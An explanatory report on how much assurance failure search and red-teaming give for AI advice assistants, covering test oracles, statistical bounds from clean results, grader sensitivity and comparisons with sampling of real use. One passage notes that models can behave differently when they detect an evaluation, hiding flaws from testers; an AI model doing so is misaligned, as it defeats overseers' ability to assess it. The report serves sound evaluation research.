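# Searching for failures as assurance when no one can specify correct behaviour

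## What a test oracle is and why advice lacks one

Software testing consists of running a program on chosen inputs and judging its outputs. Testers do it to find faults they can repair and to learn how far they can rely on the program. For both purposes, they need a way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. An accountant can check a payroll program by working out what each employee should receive, but it is harder to judge a chatbot's answers to people who consult it about money, illness or family. People often use chatbots this way, and *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) cites research in which practical guidance was the most common use of ChatGPT.

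Failure search is testing that actively looks for inputs on which a system fails. Developers can then repair the fault behind any failure it finds. If the search finds none, how much assurance this clean result provides depends on which failures the search could have triggered and whether anyone would have noticed them. Assurance here means justified confidence in a stated claim about how the system will behave in use.

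### Accuracy, search and samples of real use

Developers of machine-learning systems mostly measure held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) makes the usual objection that a large and diverse held-out set may measure average performance well and still miss the worst case.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested versions of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to label the sentiment of sentences. On a standard dataset, BERT was 92.7% accurate and RoBERTa 94.8%. The researchers then used templates to generate sentences that end by denying a bad expectation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The right label for these sentences is positive or neutral, but BERT got 84.8% of them wrong and RoBERTa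 7.2%. The models' failure rates on these sentences differed almost twelvefold, although their accuracy on the standard dataset differed by only about two points.

The two BERT figures are compatible because held-out accuracy averages over all the sentences in the dataset, while the failure rate covers one kind that a tester picked out. If the model failed at the same rate on such sentences in the held-out set, they could make up at most about 8.6% of it, because a larger share would push the total error rate above the model's actual 7.3%. Neither figure shows how often an airline's customers would run into the error, which depends on how often they write such sentences.

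Operational testing estimates a program's reliability by running it on inputs drawn at the frequencies expected in real use and counting the failures. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) contrasts this with failure search, which the paper calls debug testing. Failure search may find more faults if the tester has good intuitions about where they are, but it can also waste effort on failures that almost no user would encounter, and it gives no defensible estimate of how reliable the program is afterwards. The estimate from operational testing is defensible only if the sample matches real use. Held-out accuracy can also estimate reliability under that condition, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that held-out sets often carry the same biases as the training data.

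### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure for deciding whether an output is correct for a given input. Ribeiro and colleagues had one because each template fixed the acceptable labels in advance, so they could mark every generated sentence. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In a later passage, which the software tester Michael Bolton reprints on DevelopSense, Howden wrote that testing requires an external mechanism for checking output. He said this could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, or informal descriptions of the design and requirements.

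Elaine Weyuker then drew attention to programs for which testers have no such mechanism, and called them non-testable. People write some of these programs to find an answer they don't already have. Weyuker and a colleague, Davis, proposed a substitute called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program written by a separate team. The tester compares the outputs of the two versions. A disagreement shows that at least one version is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both teams may have made the same mistake.

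Advice often has no single correct answer, unlike Weyuker's programs, which have one even if nobody knows it yet. Suppose a person tells an assistant that their mother has become seriously ill and that they have no savings, and asks whether to leave their job to care for her. One sensible adviser might suggest asking the employer for unpaid leave before deciding anything. Another might think that the time left with her matters most, and help the person plan how to leave. Both answers are acceptable, and reasonable advisers will keep disagreeing about which is better. Other answers are plainly bad, such as describing a legal right to paid leave that does not exist where the person lives, or recommending that they resign at once without mentioning how to pay the rent.

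A tester can check a program's output even when many answers are acceptable. Frankl and colleagues define a specification as a set of input-output pairs that describe allowed behaviour, and a program fails on an input when it produces an output outside the allowed pairs. This definition lets an input have more than one permitted output. A route planner asked for any route under an hour may have hundreds of correct outputs, each trivial to check. A tester can't check answers to the job question this way because nobody can write down the set of allowed answers.

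Barr and colleagues classify oracles by the source of their information. A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal specification. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use leap years as an example. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100 it must also be divisible by 400, so a program that accepts 1900 is wrong. There is no comparable rule for checking advice about whether to resign.

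A derived oracle draws on other material, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a pseudo-oracle. It can also use metamorphic relations, rules that the outputs for related inputs must satisfy together. A tester could put the job question to last year's version of the assistant or to a rival product. But last year's version may have ignored the savings too, and Mughal and Bilal warn that agreement is weaker evidence when the versions are less independent, and weakest when one model wrote them all.

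An implicit oracle detects behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, especially a crash. For the assistant, it would catch an empty reply or one that stops mid-sentence. The remaining kind is the human oracle, a person who reads the output and judges it. Testers of advice depend on human oracles most, but software researchers had concentrated on other kinds. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 concerned specified oracles and 56 concerned ways to cope without an automated oracle.

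Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for ordinary software, and found that just over half reach a verdict without a specification. They propose asking what someone would point to in defence of any given verdict. In the job question, someone who objects that the assistant misstated the law can point to a statute, and someone who objects that it ignored the user's savings can point to the user's message. Someone who objects that it should have told the user to stay in work can offer only an opinion, though it may be a good one.

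### Recognising a bad answer without knowing a good one

Weyuker also observed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. In Bolton's example, a tester who knows that a cosine must lie between -1 and 1 can reject 4.2 without calculating anything. Bolton therefore redefines an oracle as a means of recognising a problem rather than a check on correctness.

The case for searching for failures in advice rests on readers being able to recognise some failures even when they can't confirm that an answer is correct. A reader with no view on whether the person should leave work can still see that an answer ignored the lack of savings. Barr and colleagues define a ground truth as an oracle that is always right. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A reader who rejects answers only for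 misstating the law or ignoring the savings is close to complete, because hardly any good answers do either. But the same reader is far from sound, because a great many poor answers avoid both faults. This report calls such a reader a partial oracle, though Barr and colleagues use "partial" for oracles that can answer for only some inputs. Rejection by a partial oracle is strong evidence of a failure, but acceptance is very little evidence that an answer is correct.

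Some evidence suggests that people can do this kind of recognition consistently. Ariel and Laban studied assistants that offer comfort in place of help. In one example, a frightened user has just lost a job, has two months of savings, and asks what to do first. The researchers scored 4,134 responses from 18 models to 230 such scenarios, judging among other things whether each response took account of the hard constraint in the user's situation, where there was one. Two outside raters scored a sample of 191 responses. Their weighted kappa on the treatment of constraints, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.89. That is high, but the scenarios made agreement easier. The researchers included a verifiable constraint wherever the design called for one, and rewrote any scenario that lacked clear boundaries for raters. Real users don't prepare their questions this way,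 and two raters who agree may both be wrong.

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) shows how much a partial oracle can leave undecided. Its opening example is a parent who needs a car with six seats. Recommending a five-seat car is an error, while the choice between two suitable minivans is a trade-off. The researchers took 149 real requests with an explicit requirement about drivetrain or transmission, collected three answers per request from each of seven models, and checked the recommended cars against official records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed that 34 of the 3,129 answers conflicted with the request and 356 met the requirement. They could not classify the other 2,739, often because the answer did not identify the exact version of the car.

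A drivetrain is about as easy to check as anything in advice, yet the audit confirmed only 80 of GPT-5's 447 answers as meeting the requirement. It confirmed no conflicts, and the other 367 answers stayed unresolved or fell into other categories. Mistral-14B, the weakest model, had 17 confirmed conflicts, which are 3.8% of all its answers but nearly half of the 35 that the audit confirmed as either meeting the requirement or conflicting with it. Hallak and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a minimum and decline to rank the models.

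### Four reasons for lacking an answer

"There is no right answer" can describe several different predicaments, and a tester has to know which one applies, because the remedies differ.

Sometimes a correct answer exists but is expensive to check. Whether the person has a right to carer's leave is a question of law, which an employment lawyer could settle for one reply but hardly for ten thousand generated ones. Many of the unresolved cars present the same problem, because each has a definite drivetrain but the auditors lacked the evidence to establish it. More money and better records would allow more of these answers to be checked.

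Experts sometimes disagree about a fact, such as how hard it is to return to a given profession after two years away. In that case somebody is mistaken, and further research might show who. They may also disagree because the decision is what *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), borrowing a term from earlier work, describes as preference-sensitive, meaning that several options are defensible and the choice depends on how the individual weighs benefits and risks. A tester who uses a majority vote of experts as the oracle will treat both kinds of disagreement alike and mark a defensible minority answer as a failure.

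The quality of some advice shows only later. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found no established and validated framework for rating everyday advice on well-being, so it used its own rating statements. It also told raters to imagine the recipient following the advice consistently for a few months. Their ratings are therefore forecasts by people who will never learn the outcome. Even the real outcome is limited evidence of whether the advice was good. If someone is advised to resign and regrets it, nobody can observe the year in which they stayed, and a sound decision can turn out badly through no fault of the adviser.

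The hardest case is when people disagree about the standard itself. Two advisers might agree on every fact and forecast and still differ over how much a grown child owes a parent, and no measurement will settle the disagreement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives reason to doubt that agreement with what the user already wants is a neutral substitute. Participants reading advice on dilemmas favoured an advisor that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from theirs. A tester can, however, adopt a standard openly. Ariel and Laban score each response against the user's stated goal, and expressly leave aside whether some users would have preferred a gentler reply. If the test finds no failures, that result holds only relative to the chosen standard, which others may not accept.

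The job question has all four problems. The law takes effort to check, career advisers will disagree, the consequences take years to appear, and families have different views of duty. A tester who asks only whether the reply was good will get an answer that doesn't separate these problems.

### From a clean result to a claim about use

In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini write that testing has an obvious role in finding bugs and a less obvious one in evaluating reliability. They add that no test short of an exhaustive one can prove that a program has no faults, and that testers often infer future reliability from a finite series of tests in an arbitrary way. "We searched and found nothing, so it is safe" is an example. "Safe" is too vague to check, and a claim such as "seldom misstates employment law to users in this country" would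 be closer to checkable. Even with a definite claim, the inference assumes that the search would have reached a failure if there were any, that someone would have recognised it, and that the tests resemble use.

Frankl and colleagues say that whether a search reaches failures depends on whether the tester's assumptions about bugs match reality. A tester who expects legal errors may write hundreds of questions about leave entitlements and never invent a user without savings. With language models, even the right question may not reveal a failure, because the same input can produce different outputs. An assistant might mention the money problem in nine replies out of ten and omit it in the tenth. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish atomic oracles, which judge a single run, from aggregated oracles, which combine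 verdicts on many runs of the same input. In an extended version from 2026, Dobslaw and colleagues examined six open-source testing frameworks and found none with an explicit mechanism for handling repeated evaluations of one input.

Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the two errors in recognising failures the miss and the false alarm. Sensitivity is the probability that someone recognises a real failure once the system has produced it, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that someone reports an acceptable output as a failure. A grader who knows no employment law will miss a confident falsehood about paid leave. Using a judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) or people with a rubric (a written list of things an answer must or must not do) changes the sensitivity, for better or worse, and someone still has to measure it.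 If nobody recognises the failures that a search reaches, the tester's report will look the same as a report on a faultless system.

Trying to find more failures can also make them harder to recognise. Barr and colleagues note that machine-generated inputs tend to differ from those a program receives in use, and that people need longer to understand what such an input represents before they can judge the output. They cite experiments by Afshan and colleagues, who used a language model to make generated text strings more readable and found that people then judged the test cases faster and more accurately. A contrived version of the job question might well expose a weakness in the assistant, but it may also leave the grader unsure what a decent reply would have been.

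The premise least likely to hold in failure search is that tests resemble use, because the searcher deliberately departs from ordinary inputs. A failure found this way still counts, but a clean result directly concerns only the inputs searched. Extending it to users requires a further argument that their situations fall within what the tester covered. People who really face the job question may write long, disordered messages, mention the missing savings once in the middle, and come back the next day with a changed story. Trying every variation of a tidy one-paragraph question does not cover such conversations.

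## What a search that finds nothing proves

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a machine at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs, and at tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the multiplier as a black box can check only a tiny sample and may miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

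As Dijkstra remarked, tests cannot prove that a program has no faults. People who ask an AI assistant about leave from work could accept a weaker assurance, such as that it misstates employment law in fewer than one reply in a thousand. A search that finds no failures can support such a claim, and probability theory shows how strongly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently and recognises every failure. The system passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 520 trials in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Finding no failures in 520 trials is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

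To turn this into a bound, the tester finds the failure rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If 520 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the statistical rule of three when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. By this rule, after 50 operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3 in 50, or 6%.

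Showing that failures are rare takes very long tests. In an example from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), supporting a limit of one failure in a billion runs takes about three billion clean runs. The paper proposes an alternative close to Dijkstra's recommendation to study a program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. If an analysis proves the program correct everywhere except in a small region of inputs, the failure rate cannot exceed the probability that an input falls in that region. The tester then needs to sample only there, or not at all if that probability is low enough.

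Such a proof needs a specification, and nobody has one for good advice. When programmers objected that real requirements are often incomplete, Dijkstra replied in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* that parts of an incomplete requirement may still be exact. For instance, a developer might prove that the software around an assistant never sends a reply without a link to official guidance, but this would not show that the advice in the reply is sound.

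Bertolino and Strigini show that "95%" is not the probability that the tested claim is true. In their example, 200 of 10,000 programs are free of faults, and a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a series of tests. The 200 faultless programs all pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. Only 29% of the programs that pass are free of faults, although each has passed the tests with "95% confidence". To estimate the probability that a given program is faultless, an assessor also needs to know how likely it was to be faultless before the tests.

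### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should move such an earlier belief. Red-teaming is failure search in which the testers play the part of attackers. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let q1 be the probability that one trial reports a failure if the system is unsafe, and q0 the probability that it does so if the system is acceptable. An unsafe system passes n independent trials with probability (1 − q1)ⁿ, and an acceptable one with probability (1 − q0)ⁿ. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by the likelihood ratio

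[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]ⁿ.

A clean result is more reassuring the further this ratio is below 1. Kaur measures the change in bits, where each bit halves the odds.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, the odds that it is unsafe are multiplied by 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability to about 44%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result lowers it from 50% to about 7%.

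Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that any one result can move the odds under a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring possible result is a clean run, in which no prompt produces a failure, so a clean run sets the ceiling on reassurance. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts and an acceptable failure rate half the unsafe rate, a clean run cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 14 in a million. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

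The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a search that finds no failures and cuts those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model fails on 1% of them, but 92,097 if it fails on 0.01%.

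These calculations qualify the asymmetry in Dijkstra's remark. A single failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, but it may be weak evidence of how often the system fails. Kaur finds that a clean run can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% for an unsafe model and 0.5% for an acceptable one, a clean run provides 3.8 bits of evidence for the acceptable model and a single failure provides 2.8. Both results favour the acceptable model because the unsafe one would fail about five times on average. For rare harms, a failure is much stronger evidence than a clean run. With rates of one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, a clean run provides 0.04 bits for the acceptable model, while one failure provides almost a full bit for the unsafe one.

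### Campaigns, trials and controls

The same formula applies when testers adapt their prompts to the system's replies. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign has a 90% chance of producing a failure if the system is unsafe and a 10% chance if it is acceptable. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A second campaign also has a 90% chance of producing a failure if the system is unsafe, but it is so aggressive, or counts such small blemishes, that it has an 85% chance even if the system is acceptable. Five campaigns of this second kind that find nothing together provide only 2.92 bits.

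Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure. Both campaigns would have a rate of 90% against unsafe systems. To weigh a clean result, a reader also needs to know how often the campaign would have succeeded against an acceptable system. Kaur chose these probabilities to illustrate the formula and did not measure them on any real campaign.

An adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has followed a single line of attack. If the expert never thinks of a user without savings, all hundred prompts will miss the same problem. Counting each prompt as a trial in the formula would turn 3.17 bits into 317. A second trial requires running the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the earlier attempt.

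Fixed sets of prompts have a milder version of the problem, because their writers often produce many variants from one template. Kaur estimates how much information is lost using a standard approximation from survey statistics. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Testers may also report results in a different unit from the one that matters to users. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

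To estimate q1, testers need to run the same campaign on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. Without one, a clean result may mean only that the campaign was weak. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their campaigns succeed against them. A small control experiment still leaves considerable uncertainty. If ten independent campaigns against the control all succeed, the 95% lower bound on q1 is only 74%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. At that bound, with q0 still at 10%, a clean campaign would provide 1.8 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

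The control must also resemble the system under test. Kaur points out that models can behave differently when they detect an evaluation. A search that finds a flaw in the control may therefore miss the same flaw in a system that hides it. Bertolino and Strigini doubt that faults planted in a complex piece of ordinary software represent its real faults.

Estimating q0 is even harder, because testers need a system they know to be acceptable. For advice, that brings back the oracle problem, since somebody has to establish that the system's answers are good enough. Where nobody can estimate q0, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence.

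### Failures that nobody recognises

The rule of three assumes that someone recognises every failure. The following adjustment is this report's own derivation. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and graders recognise each failure with probability s, their sensitivity. Each trial then produces a reported failure with probability s × p. If n independent trials produce no reported failures, the rule bounds s × p at about 3/n, and so bounds the failure rate p at about 3/(ns).

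With perfect graders, 3,000 clean trials put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the graders recognise only one failure in five, the same trials give a bound of 0.5%, and the tester would need 15,000 clean trials to restore the 0.1% bound. False alarms do not invalidate the bound, because they only make a clean result less likely, but they matter more when graders do report failures.

If s is zero, there is no bound. This can happen for one kind of failure even when graders detect others well. Suppose they recognise nine in ten answers that ignore a user's lack of savings, but never notice an invented right to paid leave. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the rate of the first failure is about 0.11%. The assistant could still invent the right to paid leave in every answer without changing the tester's record. Averaging sensitivity across both kinds of failure would hide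 this.

*The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) analyses the same difficulty for conventional software. It finds that the usual calculation overstates confidence when some failures go unobserved. Testers may still be able to support claims of very low failure rates, but imperfect detection can limit how much confidence they can justify.

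Suppose there is a 10% chance that the graders cannot detect the kind of failure the tester is looking for. A system that fails in this way every time would then have at least a 10% chance of a clean result, whether the tester runs a hundred trials or a million. More trials cannot bring that chance below 10%, but evidence about the graders could.

Sensitivity affects Kaur's measure as well. Kaur calls q1 and q0 elicitation rates and notes that they depend on the scoring rule as well as on the model. A campaign may produce a failure that nobody reports, so it helps to separate producing a failure from recognising it. If graders recognise only 30% of the failures a campaign produces, and raise no false alarms, the reporting rates fall from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.27 and 0.03. The evidence from one clean campaign then drops from 3.17 bits to 0.41. The table applies the same adjustment to other examples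 from Kaur.

| Clean result | q1 and q0 with perfect graders | Bits if s = 1 | Bits if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 and 0.0005 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| One discriminating campaign | 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.17 | 0.41 |
| Five discriminating campaigns | 0.9 and 0.1 | 15.85 | 2.05 |
| Five undiscriminating campaigns | 0.9 and 0.85 | 2.92 | 0.15 |

With the weaker graders, the fixed prompts lose 70% of their evidence, in line with the drop in sensitivity, but the discriminating campaign loses 87%. Its evidence was strong because an unsafe system had only a 10% chance of passing. The weaker graders raise that chance to 73%, so it would take eight clean campaigns to provide as much evidence as one did with perfect graders.

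Testers can correct for imperfect graders if they measure how often the graders err. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to do this when a language model acts as judge. The tester first runs the judge on answers whose quality is known, to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. These estimates determine how many failures the judge can report before the tester can no longer claim that the true failure rate is below a chosen limit. Somebody must still supply correct verdicts for the first set of answers, and those answers must resemble the ones the judge will grade later.

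According to Kaur, when the budget cannot grow, increasing detection sensitivity is the only way to make a rare harm detectable with a fixed set of prompts. One way to increase it is to use a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers. This raises the rate of reported failures in unsafe systems, but it may also raise the rate in acceptable ones. If someone testing an advice assistant counts every unsympathetic sentence as a failure, almost any assistant will produce some, and the search may become worse at distinguishing good assistants from bad ones.

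### Testability and severity

Bertolino and Strigini define testability as the probability that a test rejects a program, given that the program is faulty. This combines reaching a failure with recognising it, since it is the product of the probability that a fault produces an error during the test and the probability that the oracle notices the error. They call the second probability coverage, and it plays the same role as sensitivity does here. Earlier researchers defined testability as the probability that a faulty program fails, which leaves out the oracle.

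If a program passes all T tests, the odds that it is faulty are multiplied by (1 − testability)ᵀ. This is Kaur's ratio when the acceptable program is perfect (q0 = 0). When testability is low, even a long series of passed tests changes the odds little. If a program has a 10% chance of being faultless and a testability of one in 10,000, passing 1,000 tests raises that chance only to about 11%.

Higher testability makes a clean result more informative, but Bertolino and Strigini warn against pursuing it regardless of the consequences. A program whose faults cause frequent failures is easy to test, but if it passes by luck, its users will run into those failures often. Recognising failures better avoids this danger, because it exposes faults without making the program fail more often. For an advice system, this is a reason to spend money on better graders.

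Repairs make a search less informative over time. Bertolino and Strigini observe that debugging tends to remove the faults that the current tests trigger most easily, so any that remain are harder to trigger with those tests. If a developer fixes an assistant after each round of similar questions about leave entitlements, a clean result in a later round is weaker evidence than one in the first round would have been. Bertolino and Strigini therefore expect testers to switch to other kinds of input as debugging proceeds.

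In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) gives a more general condition, that a claim has passed a severe test only if the data agree with it and it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. Suppose the claim is that an assistant fails on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, when the true rate is exactly 0.1%. In 3,000 trials, graders who recognise every failure would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but graders who recognise one failure in five would have only a 45% chance. If the less reliable graders find no failures, the claim has therefore passed a much weaker test.

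In an earlier book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for the extreme case, where the method had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim even if they existed. One of her examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University that relied on a model that supposedly predicted how patients would respond to chemotherapy. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had removed over half of the samples and kept those that fitted the model best. A tester who quietly drops the prompts on which an assistant failed produces a clean result in much the same way.

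The book also gives an everyday example of a test that deserves trust. Mayo weighs herself on several scales before and after a trip, and all of them show a gain of about four pounds. The scales had also registered the extra three pounds when she held three one-pound copies of a book, and they showed no change in the books' weight after the trip. It would be a strange coincidence if all the scales weighed the books correctly but were wrong about her. The books serve as a positive control, and red-teamers who report finding no failures without such a control are asking readers to trust a method that hasn't been checked.

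Severity does not measure the probability that a claim is true, and Mayo does not intend it to. Bertolino and Strigini's 10,000 programs faced equally severe tests, yet most of those that passed were faulty. Someone deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know both how well the test could have exposed a problem and how common that problem is in similar assistants.

### From the test to real use

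All these bounds apply only to the inputs from which the tester sampled. Kaur shows that a clean result on its own places no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures may all lie in a group of inputs that is rare in the test but common in use. Suppose that long, disordered messages make up one in 100,000 test inputs but a fifth of real ones, and that an assistant mishandles all of them and no others. Then 3,000 trials have a 97% chance of finding no failures, in which case the tester will report an upper bound of 0.1% even though one real reply in five is bad.

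To rule this out, the tester needs a linking assumption, a claim about how the test relates to real use. A simple one is that no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most k times the rate in the test. If k is 10, a bound of 0.1% in the test becomes 1% in use. In the example of the disordered messages, k is 20,000, so the test gives no useful bound. The tester cannot determine k from the clean result alone.

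Kaur gives some evidence that the assumption is doubtful for common benchmarks. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A difference in wording does not prove that failure rates differ. Most of these users were also not attacking the model, so the benchmarks may still resemble the messages that real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such messages to compare them with.

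A tester who could show that a program has no faults would not need to relate the tests to how the program is used, because a faultless program cannot fail on any mix of inputs. Bertolino and Strigini count this as an advantage of aiming for perfection, since the tester can then choose whichever inputs expose faults best. They also consider complex programs unlikely to be faultless. The developer of an advice assistant would have even less reason to expect perfection.

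For tasks with several stages, what a clean test record shows about real use also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with four stages. The testers start the agent ten times at each stage, and it never succeeds. This record supports a completion risk of at most 1% over 169 attempts if every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, but over only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent would do no better at any stage in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

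Defenders of failure search can reply that a search need not resemble real use to be informative. Its purpose may be to find out whether a system has a particular flaw, and a search that separates flawed systems from sound ones can do this with little testing. The single campaign that yields 3.17 bits provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000. Two such campaigns cut the odds that a system is unsafe more than tenfold. Kaur therefore presents the limits on clean results as an argument against red-teaming that separates flawed systems from sound ones poorly, not against red-teaming in general.

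The reply is sound for the flaw that the campaign can detect, but the system may be unsafe in some other way. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a category of risk may still be likely even if red-teaming has not revealed it. Mayo makes a related objection to comparing only two hypotheses when others are possible. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, and so favours the claim that 90% are white, but it hardly tests that claim against the other possible percentages.

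The campaign compares an acceptable system with one that has the same flaw as the positive control. Suppose the control misstates employment law, but the assistant under test instead encourages frightened users to resign. If a campaign about employment law has a 15% chance of exposing this second flaw and a 10% chance of reporting a failure in an acceptable system, a clean result provides only 0.08 bits of evidence that the assistant lacks the second flaw, but 3.17 bits that it lacks the legal one.

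## Models comparing failure search with sampling of real use

Most searches find failures, and developers then change the system so that it no longer fails in those ways. Users care how often it fails after those repairs. In *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997) proposed judging testing methods by how reliable the system is after repair, which they call delivered reliability. Earlier studies had mostly compared methods by their chance of triggering at least one failure. By that measure, finding a failure that no user will ever meet counts as much as finding one that thousands will.

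### Failure regions and repairs

In their model, Frankl and colleagues define a failure region as a set of failing inputs that some change to the program corrects. They use this term instead of "fault" because programmers can usually correct a failure in many ways and will then disagree about what the fault was. For an advice assistant, one region might contain every question that leads it to invent a right to paid leave. A change counts as a fix only if it removes the failures that prompted it and adds no new ones.

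Each region has a failure rate q, the probability that an input from real use falls in it, and a detection rate d, the probability that a single test in a failure search does. In operational testing the two are equal, because the tester draws inputs from real use. If testers notice every failure and each one leads to the removal of its whole region, the expected failure rate after T tests is

Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ for failure search, and Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ for operational testing.

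Each term is the failure rate of one region multiplied by the probability that all T tests miss it.

With a single failure region, search delivers the better program whenever a search test is more likely than a real query to hit that region (d > q). But if an expert has to write each search test, and a test is 50 times as likely as a real query to hit the region but costs 100 times as much, the money is better spent on real queries.

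When a program has several failure regions, one testing method can find more failures than another and still leave a worse program. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing failures with apparent success, but the regions they remove would rarely have caused failures in use.

### An example with two regions

Suppose one real query in 1,000 falls in region A and one in 1,000,000 falls in region B. One tester runs a search that has a 30% chance of finding A and a 90% chance of finding B. Another runs 1,000 real queries instead. The table compares the results after repair, counting the harm from one failure in A as 1.

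| | Failure search | 1,000 real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding A | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Chance of finding B | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Expected number of regions found | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected failure rate after repair | 0.00070 | 0.00037 |
| Expected cost per query if a failure in B costs 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0104 |

On average, the search finds nearly twice as many failure regions as sampling does, but it leaves almost twice the failure rate because it usually misses A. The search leaves less expected harm only if a failure in B is more than about 370 times as harmful as one in A. Frankl and colleagues measure the importance of a failure only by its frequency, though they note that a tester could apply their results separately to failures of different severity.

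The search's advantage in expected cost also depends on reviewers recognising failures in B. Suppose the search triggers a failure in B only once, and reviewers recognise one such failure in five. The chance of finding B then drops from 90% to 18%, and the expected cost rises to 0.0089, not far below the expected cost after sampling.

A real tester knows none of the probabilities in the table. After the repairs, the tester can estimate the new failure rate from a fresh sample of real use, but not from a search, because failures may occur at a different rate in a search than in use. When the remaining failures are extremely rare, however, sampling has almost no chance of triggering them, so search is the only hope of improving the program further. Even if the search succeeds, demonstrating the improvement would require an infeasibly large sample of real use.

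### How much the searcher has to know

Which method is better can change as testing continues. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has 20 failure regions, one of them ten times as large as any other. Failure search is good at finding the large region but very unlikely to find the others. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.00226 with search and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two rates are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the rate is 0.0007 with operational testing but still 0.0019 with search, which has found none of the 19 smaller regions. The tester cannot tell when to switch methods, because that depends on the regions that have not been found.

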